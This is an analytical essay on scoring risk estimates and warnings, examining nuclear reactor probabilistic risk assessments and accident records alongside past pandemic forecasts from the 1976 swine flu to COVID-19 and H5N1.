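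Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, each pump fails 1 time in 100, and heat removal fails 1 time in 10,000. These numbers are invented. If the reactor shuts down as it should, there are two ways to damage the core:

| What goes wrong after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pumps fail** | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 10 million |
| **A pump works, but heat removal fails** | 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

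The total is 2 in 10 million, about as low as the manufacturers' figures, although no single part is especially reliable.

Analysts estimate the failure rate of each pump with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. A pump might fail because of a faulty switch (0.2%), a stuck valve (0.3%) or a loss of power (0.5%). Any one of these is enough to make the pump fail, so the analysts add the probabilities and get 1%. They multiply probabilities only when several things have to fail together. A full PRA does this for thousands of paths and adds up the results.

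Multiplying the two pumps' failure rates assumes the pumps fail independently. If both run on the same power supply, a power failure stops both, and the chance of losing both pumps rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. The core damage frequency is then about 5 in a million, roughly 26 times the first estimate.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Raju notes that the station had 13 backup diesel generators. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once, and three reactors melted down. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, and they failed independently, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 85 billion.

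PRAs have allowed for shared causes since the 1970s, and no competent analyst would have treated the generators as independent. But estimating how often a shared cause will occur and what it will affect is much harder. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, point out that PRAs usually cover one reactor at a time and treat the plant as largely closed off from its surroundings. Both simplifications fail when a wave hits several reactors and the roads, power lines and emergency services around them.

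### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years and about $4 million on it. They estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors they expected the country to have by about 1980. They thought most melts would kill nobody. They put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million a year across all 100 reactors, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many Americans.

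They estimated that the probabilities could be off by up to a factor of five in either direction. They also thought it unlikely that they had overlooked any accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method and recommended using it more widely. But the group could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and inadequate treatment of failures with shared causes. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed, and noted that no event tree can be complete. In a dissenting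 footnote, one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience.

In a policy statement of 18 January 1979, the NRC's commissioners said that they no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. They also withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary, which contained the comparison with meteorites, but still supported more use of PRA in regulation. Hendrie (1979), then the NRC's chairman, sent the statement to Congress. Ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

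American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Under Rasmussen's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt that early was about 2%. But ending the count at the accident exaggerates the estimate's failure, just as starting a count of magnetic storms with the first storm exaggerates their frequency. American reactors of this general type later reached about 3,840 reactor-years with no second core-damage accident. Under Rasmussen's estimate, the chance of at least one such accident over that whole period was 17%, so the single accident is unremarkable.

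A rival correction, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, did worse. It defended the original numbers, arguing that they were most likely 12 times too high and that the error bars were 13 times too small. If the true frequency had been 1 in 240,000 reactor-years, the chance of even one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would have been 1.6%. The criticism of the error bars has held up better.

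### Counting the world's accidents

Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in the 15,247 reactor-years accumulated worldwide by the end of 2012, or one per 1,906 reactor-years. Three were at Fukushima, two at Saint-Laurent in France, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (in 1986) and Greifswald in East Germany. His table dates Three Mile Island to 1977 instead of 1979, which does not affect the count.

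The NRC's goal for reactors is an estimated core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000. At exactly that rate, we would expect about 1.5 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. If accidents are independent and the rate is constant, the number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly *n* when the expected number is *m* is

*mⁿe⁻ᵐ/n!*

If the world's reactors as a group had met the goal, the probability of eight or more accidents would have been about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. So if eight is the right count, they almost certainly did not meet it.

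The answer depends heavily on how accidents are counted. Raju treats Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the total of reactor-years. That is right for estimating how many reactors suffer damage, but the Poisson formula requires independent events, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Counting Fukushima once leaves six accidents. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count only four, leaving out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald but including a British accident in 1967. Some analysts count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

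The end date matters too. Fukushima prompted much of this counting, so studies published soon afterwards stopped the clock at a bad moment. The world's 440 or so reactors add a little over 400 reactor-years annually, which brings the total to roughly 21,000 by the end of 2026, with no further core-damage accident. The table gives the chance of at least as many accidents as each count if the true rate were 1 in 10,000:

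| Accidents counted | To the end of 2012 (1.5 expected) | To the end of 2026 (2.1 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| **8 (Raju, Fukushima as three)** | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| **6 (Raju, Fukushima as one)** | 0.5% | 2% |
| **4 (Rose and Sweeting)** | 7% | 16% |
| **3 (the best-known accidents)** | 20% | 35% |

Six is probably the fairest count for this test, since melted fuel is core damage even when little radioactivity escapes. On that count, the record still suggests a rate above 1 in 10,000, but much less strongly than it did in 2012. Rose and Sweeting estimate one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548, which only just includes the goal of 1 in 10,000.

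### Can old accidents refute estimates for new reactors?

Raju mainly criticizes the manufacturers' estimates. If the estimate for the EPR, 7 accidents in 10 million reactor-years, were correct, we would expect about 0.01 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. Given eight accidents, he calculates a probability of about 5 in 10²⁴ that the true frequency is that low.

But none of those accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000. The calculation shows that past reactors were not that safe, and the manufacturers did not claim they were. Raju anticipates this objection and repeats the calculation with safety improving exponentially as the industry gains experience. The probability rises but is still only about 3 in 10¹⁶. However, he assumes that safety has improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors. Reducing the observed average of 5 in 10,000 to 7 in 10 million requires a more than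 700-fold improvement, so his assumption nearly rules out the manufacturers' claim before he considers any data.

A better criticism is that experience can't support the manufacturers' figures either. By the rule of three, it would take about 4 million reactor-years without an accident to bring the 95% upper limit on the accident rate down to 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. The world's present fleet would need almost 10,000 years to accumulate that much experience. Estimates for aircraft can be tested sooner. Raju mentions that Boeing expected the batteries of its 787 to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, and that it happened twice in the first 52,000. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 70,000.

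### The regulator's reply

After Fukushima, several critics estimated accident frequency from worldwide accident counts. NRC staff responded in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), objecting that a world average treats all reactors as interchangeable. Probabilistic risk assessments for American boiling-water reactors alone give frequencies from about 4 in a million to 8 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a factor of 20. Reactors have also changed over time, partly in response to the accidents being counted. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk at a particular plant today.

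They also estimate the frequency statistically. One accident in 3,840 American reactor-years gives a rate of about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a range from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000. Recent PRAs for 61 American reactors average about 5 in 100,000, which is one sixth of the statistical estimate but well inside its range, so we can't tell from the American record which figure is better.

Siu and colleagues insist that probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) "do not make predictions". They compare a PRA to a gambler's knowledge that seven is the most likely total of two dice, which doesn't mean that the next roll will be a seven. A PRA can be useful even if its estimate of the overall accident frequency is wrong. It can identify the weakest part of a plant. It can also compare the plant before and after a change, since many errors appear in both estimates and largely cancel. In 1988,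 after PRAs had shown how dangerous a complete loss of alternating-current power could be, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to be able to withstand one for a set time.

Siu and colleagues put the chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States at about 5% over ten years if conditions stayed the same. We can score that probability as a forecast whether or not they call it a prediction. The ten years ended in September 2026 without such an accident, which gives a Brier score of 0.0025. A forecast based on the statistical estimate of 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, applied to 100 reactors, would have been 26% and scored 0.067. The decade without an accident favours the lower forecast by only about 1.3 to 1, and it would take some 90 years without one to reach 10 to 1.

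PRA estimates look least accurate for large releases of radioactivity. Sornette and colleagues take 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year as a cautious PRA figure for a large early release from an existing plant. At that rate, 0.1 to 0.15 releases would be expected in the history they cover, but they count between two and four, depending on how they treat Fukushima. One was at Chernobyl, whose reactor lacked the strong containment building that most other power reactors have. If Chernobyl is excluded and Fukushima is counted once, one release remains, and the PRA figure gives a 10% to 14% chance of at least one. Sornette and colleagues caution against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers.

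The regulator is right that a world average is a poor guide to a single plant, but, as the critics argue, the industry's experience does not support totals below one in a million. The record does not show that probabilistic risk assessment is useless for finding weak points or that the estimates for American plants are wrong.

### Allowing for a flawed calculation

Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty ranges published with PRAs typically cover the inputs, such as how often a pump fails, but not errors in the model itself. To correct for this, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have proposed adding the risk if the calculation is sound to the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by the probability of that case.

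Suppose a manufacturer calculates a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 million. You think there is a 1% chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, and that the frequency would then be 1 in 10,000. The figure you should use is

*0.99 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/10,000 = about 1.1 in a million*

The corrected figure is 11 times the manufacturer's, and 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the manufacturer adds another safety system and calculates 1 in 100 million, the corrected figure falls only to about 1.0 in a million. Once the calculated risk is low enough, checking the calculation reduces the estimated risk more than adding safety systems on paper. By the same arithmetic, if an accident happens in the reactor's first year, the probability that the calculation was flawed rises from 1% to 91%.

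The weak point of the correction is the assumed 1% chance of a flaw, which nobody can measure directly. The history of PRA suggests that it should not be much lower. Rasmussen's team analyzed a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 only cursorily, and analysts developed detailed fire models only afterwards. Earlier PRAs had also mostly ignored reactors during shutdown, but a French study in about 1990 found that they could be nearly as dangerous then as at full power. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, the corrected figure is about 10 in a million.

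The inputs to these estimates have a better record. Siu and colleagues report that estimated failure rates for individual components broadly agree with operating experience. The estimates for four of the five types of safety system that researchers compared also agree, and there were too few data on the fifth. A flaw is therefore more likely to lie in a missing accident path or an underestimated shared cause of failure than in the failure rate of a component such as a valve.

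Raju argues that reactor suppliers don't trust their own estimates of accident frequency. India capped compensation for an accident at about 25 billion rupees. At 1 accident in 10 million reactor-years, insuring that sum would cost a supplier about 2,500 rupees a year per reactor, yet foreign suppliers refused contracts because they might have to pay part of the compensation. They may also have feared that a future government would ignore the cap, so their refusal is only weak evidence of what they believe about the risk.

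### Near misses as extra data

Plants report many small failures that never damage a core, and analysts can count each one as a fraction of an accident. The fraction is the probability, calculated with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), that everything else needed for core damage would also have failed, given what did fail.

In the invented plant above, suppose inspectors find that one pump has been broken for six months. The chance of a pipe break in that time was 1 in 2,000, and the other pump, if independent, had a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The broken pump therefore counts as about 5 millionths of an accident, while Three Mile Island counts as one full accident. Adding up these fractions and dividing by the number of reactor-years estimates the core damage frequency from far more events than a count of meltdowns would use.

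In 1982 the NRC published a study of this kind covering 1969 to 1979. According to Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, analysts screened 19,400 reports and found 169 possible precursors to a severe accident, 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

The method relies on the PRA to supply the missing probabilities, so it misses any risks the PRA omits. Analysts can also disagree widely. For the ten most serious events, the industry's estimates averaged 11.8% of the NRC's. Lochbaum found an average of 12.7% for ten safety violations since 2000 and concluded that the gap had barely narrowed.

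His averages understate how much the gap has narrowed. The first group includes Three Mile Island, for which both sides said 100%, so the other nine must average only about 2%. The recent cases were also all ones that the NRC had rated as serious. This selection favours cases where the NRC's estimate was high, and would make the industry look complacent even if both sides were equally accurate on average. A factor of eight is still a large disagreement between people assessing the same plant.

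Small accidents may also be a poor guide to large ones. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 nuclear accidents, including many that never threatened a reactor core. The rate of costly accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, so someone tracking only the number of accidents would have seen steady progress. The typical loss also shrank after Three Mile Island, but the largest losses became more extreme, and Fukushima alone caused almost 60% of the total damage in the dataset.

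Reporting also varies. Rose and Sweeting found 54 known accidents in the United States, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries. They couldn't tell whether American reactors had more accidents or American authorities and journalists disclosed more of them.

Wheatley and colleagues estimated from their data a 50% chance of a loss at least as large as Three Mile Island's within ten years. That period ended in April 2025 without a reactor accident on that scale. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event occurs, so the result is weak evidence for or against their model.

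### What critics had warned of

Critics had described much of what went wrong at Three Mile Island. Two years before the accident, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the NRC's reassurances, but this was a general challenge to an estimate, not a warning of a particular event. Lewis and colleagues were more specific six months before the accident, when they complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to small coolant leaks, routine disturbances and human error, all of which the 1975 study had identified as important. At Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance led to a leak through a stuck valve, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had therefore been right about which causes mattered, even though the NRC had just withdrawn its support for their estimate of the total risk.

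The clearest warning before Chernobyl circulated only within the Soviet nuclear industry. In 1983 engineers learned from tests on a reactor of the same type that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Outside critics could hardly have identified this flaw, which remained and contributed to the explosion three years later.

In 2009, before the Fukushima accident, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura warned publicly about the tsunami hazard there. He told a government panel reviewing the plant's safety that an enormous tsunami had struck that coast in 869, but he gave no date or probability for the next one. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach about 15 metres, and had not acted on the result. Nobody has a full list of similar warnings about other coastal plants, so we can't say how much credit this one deserves.

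The industry's reassurance is easier to judge. In January 2011 the World Nuclear Association said that even a severe core melt with a breach of containment could not "create a major radiological disaster" at any reactor of Western design. Two months later, the reactors at Fukushima, which were of American design, released large amounts of radioactivity. Raju reports that the association first blamed the release on the spent fuel pools, then conceded that its statement had not applied to every Western design.

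## Pandemic warnings before and after COVID-19

Public health officials have warned of pandemics for decades, and their warnings often combine three claims: that there will be another pandemic at some point, that a particular outbreak will turn into one, and that it will kill a certain number of people. Officials can be right about one claim and badly wrong about another, so each needs its own score.

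The first claim is the easiest to get right. Since the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, pandemics have begun in 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020, or about one every 27 years. If they come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is 31% in ten years and 61% in 25. Someone who says "not if, but when" without giving a date deserves little credit, because they will almost certainly be right eventually.

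### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the *New York Times* that influenza pandemics came every 11 years. The last three had begun in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so the next was due in 1979. That same week, the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a virus resembling that of 1918 in soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) report in *The Swine Flu Affair* that one soldier died, about a dozen others fell ill and as many as 500 may have caught the virus. Nobody found human-to-human spread anywhere else.

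The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. According to the book's second chapter, *Sencer Decides*, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though Kilbourne thought one very likely. They did not discuss these figures at the meeting. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote to his superiors that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Salon's *The last great swine flu epidemic* (2009) quotes the health secretary, David Mathews, as saying that, according to projections, the virus would kill one million Americans that year.

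Mathews had combined two uncertain claims into one confident prediction. Few of the advisers expected the virus to be that severe even if it spread, and none expected a repeat of 1918, because doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows influenza.

In 1976, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. As Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but no pandemic came. Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and officials halted the programme in December.

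The claim that this outbreak would become a pandemic was therefore a false alarm. An adviser who privately put the probability at 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01. If "strong possibility" meant 65%, as Sherman Kent's "serious possibility" did, Sencer's memo gets 0.42. The predicted death toll can't be scored the same way, because it depended on a pandemic that never happened.

Kilbourne's 11-year cycle is harder to judge because the result depends on whether the mild "Russian flu" that spread around the world from 1977 counts as a pandemic. If it does, his prediction was off by two years; otherwise, the next pandemic came 30 years later than he predicted. He later acknowledged the prediction in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* and defended immediate vaccination as the best use of the science available.

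Sencer and Millar argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that the programme's $137 million budget was tiny next to the cost of a pandemic. A 10% chance of a pandemic could well justify buying vaccine, so the decision may have been better than the public forecast. But the government could have made the vaccine and waited before using it. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead the government to stockpile it instead, and got no answer. In a later chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that a second outbreak of a set size could have triggered mass vaccination. Sencer's staff had rejected stockpiling because a vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity, and influenza could spread through a city in that time.

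### Bird flu in 2005

By 2005 the H5N1 influenza virus was killing poultry across Asia and had killed dozens of people, nearly all of whom had caught it from birds. The United Nations' *Press Conference by UN System Senior Coordinator for Avian, Human Influenza* (2005) records David Nabarro, the new UN coordinator for influenza, saying on 29 September that he was "almost certain" there would be another pandemic soon. He also thought it very likely that the bird virus would jump into the human population. He said the death toll could be anything from 5 to 150 million, depending partly on how well governments prepared.

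The next day the World Health Organization (WHO) called 2 to 7.4 million deaths a reasonable working forecast, according to Dawn's *WHO backs away from forecast of 150m flu deaths*. The WHO's spokesman added that "you could pick almost any number", according to News On 6's *U.N. health agency* (2005). Journalists preferred the top of Nabarro's range. ABC News' *How Many People Could Bird Flu Kill?* even reported that he had said deaths could reach "into the hundreds of millions".

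Nabarro was right that there would be another influenza pandemic. It came less than four years later, from a different virus that had reached humans from pigs. CIDRAP's *Fineberg* gives estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths worldwide, far below both the UN and the WHO ranges. COVID-19 later killed more than 5 million people, but it doesn't count toward a forecast about the next influenza pandemic because it isn't influenza.

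Nabarro set no deadline for the bird virus, so his claim about it hasn't strictly failed. But if the chance of an H5N1 pandemic had been 20% a year, the chance of getting through the 21 years since then without one would be about 1%. At 5% a year, it would be 34%. So "very likely soon" looks wrong, though the annual risk could still have been substantial.

Nabarro also argued that the world was overdue for a pandemic because so much time had passed since 1918–19. He left out the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. The gaps between pandemics since 1957 have been 11, 41 and 11 years, which gives no reason to think they occur at regular intervals.

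### The 2009 pandemic and the inquiries

In April 2009 a new H1N1 virus appeared in Mexico, and on 11 June WHO declared a pandemic. The historian Mark Honigsbaum writes in *Putting pandemics in perspective* that early reports suggested a death rate of nearly 7% among those infected. Once researchers knew how many people had caught the virus, they cut the estimate to 0.03%. Early estimates of death rates are often too high because the sickest patients see a doctor first.

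WHO's declaration was correct in that the virus spread around the world. But on 29 April WHO had deleted from its guidance the statement that a pandemic causes "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Someone scoring the declaration under the old wording could have called it a false alarm. The timing of the change was very bad, but Honigsbaum reports that experts had recommended it in 2007 because of bird flu and that consultations had lasted 17 months, so WHO did not invent it for swine flu.

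Forecasts of the death toll were less accurate. Britain's Department of Health announced a worst case of 65,000 British deaths, and 457 people died. WHO was more careful than its critics remember. When its director-general, Margaret Chan, announced the pandemic, she said she expected it to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days.

Politicians and health experts reached opposite verdicts on the response to H1N1. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) complained that WHO had "vastly overestimated" the danger, wasted public money and made people less likely to trust the next warning. A week later an official British review called the country's $1.8 billion response "proportionate and effective", UPI (2010) reported. WHO's own review committee found no evidence of malfeasance, Infection Control Today reported in *Review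 Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*. The committee's chair, Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote the book on 1976, wrote "We were lucky this time" in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011).

The Assembly partly judged WHO by the outcome. Its better criticism, which doesn't depend on hindsight, was that WHO had been slow to revise its assessment as evidence of mild illness came in. Fineberg's remark about luck may be true, but nobody can check it, because WHO had not published a probability of a severe pandemic beforehand.

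### Ebola in 2014

In September 2014 the CDC projected that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported ones. The West African epidemic ended in 2016 with about 28,600 reported cases and 11,325 deaths, including those in neighbouring Guinea.

Newspapers repeated the 1.4 million figure without the condition. Governments sent money and troops, and people changed how they buried their dead, so the condition no longer held and the January forecast no longer applied. The same model projected about 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by 30 September, a week after publication, which left little time for anything to change. WHO had counted about 6,000 by 28 September. The September forecast was about a third too high, a much smaller error than comparing 1.4 million with 28,600 suggests.

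### The warnings before COVID-19

After Ebola, warnings became more general. In 2015 Bill Gates said that if anything killed over 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war. American intelligence chiefs mentioned pandemics in their annual reports to Congress. In September 2019, months before COVID-19 broke out, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up, warned of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people.

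De Araujo and de Vasconcelos Costa survey such documents and argue that COVID-19 should not have been a surprise. Many people did expect a pandemic, but their warnings seldom gave a probability or a date, and none could identify an outbreak that hadn't started. The Board's figure for deaths was too high. Countries had reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths to WHO by mid-2024, while WHO estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) for 2020 and 2021 alone. Gates's threshold falls between these two figures.

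Before COVID-19, British officials expected pandemic influenza to be far deadlier than any new infectious disease. The 2017 edition of the government's risk register allowed for 20,000 to 750,000 deaths in an influenza pandemic but only up to 100 from a new infectious disease. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. In an interview for *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19?* (Joi, 2026), Nikki Ikani, who studies failed warnings, points out that reports on two British exercises in 2016 had criticised the reliance on outdated influenza plans, but planners kept to influenza scenarios. A judge who asked only whether Britain had foreseen a pandemic would score the warning as correct and miss that officials had planned for the wrong disease.

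### Which countries were prepared?

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, rated 195 countries' readiness for an epidemic on a scale of 0 to 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Within months both had some of the highest COVID-19 death tolls in the world.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the index with how 36 rich countries ranked on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries on 15 May 2020. Countries with higher preparedness scores tended to do worse, with a correlation of 0.41 between preparedness and poor performance. Some of the data were bad, including a recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand, which ranked first.

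Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked 20 European countries for longer. A positive correlation here means that better-prepared countries had more deaths per person:

| Date | Correlation between index score and COVID-19 death rate |
|---|---|
| **July 2020** | +0.52 |
| **End of 2020** | none |
| **July 2021** | −0.55 |
| **End of 2021** | −0.71 |

The index looked perverse in July 2020 and useful a year later, although its scores had not changed. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later, because the virus reached some countries later than others. Anyone judging such an index should decide before a pandemic starts when to make the comparison, and should allow enough time for the virus to reach every country.

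Even the later figures support the index only modestly. With 20 countries, the 95% confidence interval around −0.55 runs from about −0.8 to −0.1. In July 2021, excess deaths correlated about as strongly with national income per person (−0.71) as with the index (−0.69), so the index may mostly have been measuring how rich countries were. Goldschmidt's sample also leaves out the United States, the index's most conspicuous failure.

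### The Rees–Pinker bet

The astronomer Martin Rees made a more precise warning than most. In 2002 he offered a public bet that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. He used "bioerror" to mean an accident with effects like those of an attack, such as a laboratory leak. He wrote in a 2003 book that he hoped to lose the bet but did not expect to, which implies he put the probability above 50%. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017.

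COVID-19 had killed a million people by the end of September 2020, so it met the bet's casualty threshold and deadline, but its cause is still disputed. Rees wins if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it passed naturally from animals to people, because no other event came close to a million casualties.

The evidence may never settle whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or an animal. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not provided information the group had requested.

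A judge can still calculate expected scores. Suppose Rees's probability was 60% and Pinker's was 5% (both numbers are invented). Rees has the better expected Brier score if the judge thinks the chance of a laboratory origin is above 32.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts, and Pinker does if it is lower. Informed people hold views both above and below 32.5%, so which forecaster scores better depends on the judge.

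### The Leeds review of predicted deaths

The origin of COVID-19 also affects estimates of future pandemics. In October 2024, REPPARE, a University of Leeds group, published *When models and reality clash: A review of predictions of epidemic and pandemic mortality*. Despite its subtitle, the paper examines only one model. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and the Center for Global Development, a research institute, had submitted the model's results to New Zealand's official COVID-19 inquiry, and REPPARE reviewed them for the same inquiry. REPPARE had already criticised an earlier version of the work.

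The model simulates outbreaks and averages the deaths. It estimates 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, compared with 1.3 million from tuberculosis, the deadliest endemic infectious disease. REPPARE compared these results with past outbreaks but did not test forecasts against later events, so the review is not a track record in the usual sense.

The reviewers found that the two largest sizes of pandemic in the model account for almost half of the expected deaths, though no pandemic that large may have happened in the past 500 years. They also object that the model relies on death rates from before antibiotics and overestimates the share of victims who will be young.

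REPPARE argued in earlier reports that international agencies had misrepresented the risk of pandemics, and it warns that spending on pandemics takes money from fighting known diseases such as tuberculosis.

Its criticism is strongest on Ebola and similar fevers. The model predicts about 19,000 deaths a year from these, more than the worst Ebola outbreak on record caused in total. For respiratory diseases, the disagreement is mostly about 1918. If that virus killed the same share of people today, the toll would be between 87 and 433 million on the model's figures. Spread over the 108 years since 1918, that alone comes to 0.8 to 4 million deaths a year, and the model's 2.5 million is in the middle of that range. Without 1918, the average falls to roughly 0.1 to 0.2 million. (Starting the count in 1918 does exaggerate the risk, as starting with the first magnetic storm did.)

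The reviewers think a repeat of 1918 is very unlikely, because most of its victims probably died of bacterial infections that antibiotics now treat. That is a good reason to lower the estimate, but COVID-19 killed at least 7 million people despite antibiotics. REPPARE would leave COVID-19 out because it may have come from a laboratory. That makes sense for estimating natural outbreaks, but a government preparing hospitals needs to plan for both natural and laboratory-caused pandemics.

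Modellers defend extreme scenarios as planning tools. Before COVID-19, British plans had a "reasonable worst case" of 750,000 deaths, which assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die. According to a planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a group of modellers recommended this figure. The document describes such an outcome as relatively unlikely and notes that the scenario leaves out any countermeasures. In *The 2009 influenza pandemic*, the official British review, Hine (2010) declined to name a better number but asked for a group to examine how officials calculated their scenarios.

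This is a fair defence of the British figure, which nobody should score as a prediction. It doesn't cover an annual average of 2.5 million deaths, which is a forecast and needs evidence for the probability of each scenario. The modellers also defend the average by arguing that leaving out disasters larger than any on record would underestimate the risk. Both sides have a point, and another century of data might not settle the disagreement.

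### How likely is another pandemic like COVID-19?

Published estimates of how often pandemics on this scale occur are much closer together. In 2021, the Center for Global Development published estimates by Metabiota, a company that Ginkgo later absorbed. The same year, Marani and colleagues calculated a figure from four centuries of epidemics. REPPARE's review gives Ginkgo's more recent estimate, and the UK's 2026 risk register includes a roughly comparable pandemic scenario.

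| Estimate | As published | Per year | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Metabiota** | 2.5–3.3% a year | 2.5–3.3% | 47–57% |
| **Marani and colleagues** | about 2% a year | 2% | 40% |
| **Ginkgo** | about 20% in ten years | 2.2% | 43% |
| **UK risk register** | 5–25% in five years | 1.0–5.6% | 23–76% |

The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because Metabiota's and Ginkgo's figures come from versions of the same model and all the estimates rely on the same few large pandemics. A simple count gives one event of this size in the 107 years since 1919, or 0.9% a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 5.2% and contains almost all of the published estimates. It would take about 170 years without another such pandemic to favor an annual probability of 2% over 3.3% by 10 to 1.

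### Bird flu again

H5N1 returned to the news in 2024, when it spread among American dairy cattle and infected farm workers. That June, Robert Redfield, a former director of the CDC, said that a bird flu pandemic was a question of when, not if, but gave no date. He said it would probably kill between 25% and 50% of those infected. No bird flu pandemic had begun by February 2026, when Joi interviewed Ikani.

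The death rate in Redfield's warning is the easiest part to question. About half of the nearly 1,000 people with confirmed H5N1 infections since 2003 have died, but doctors may have missed many mild cases, as they did with swine flu in Mexico in 2009. The current virus's death rate is also a poor guide to the death rate in a pandemic, because the virus could become more or less deadly as it adapted to spread between people.

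A more useful warning would separate the claims. For example, an agency could give the chance that H5N1 will spread widely among people before the end of 2030, and then the chance that it will kill more than a million people if it does. The first forecast could be scored in 2031 whatever happens, and the second only if the virus does spread widely.

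## Counting all warnings versus choosing famous ones

Researchers can study past warnings by starting with disasters and looking for people who foresaw them, or by choosing a set of sources and counting every warning they contain. Starting with disasters gives detailed accounts of how officials came to ignore good advice, but only counting every warning can show how often equally convincing people were wrong.

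### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

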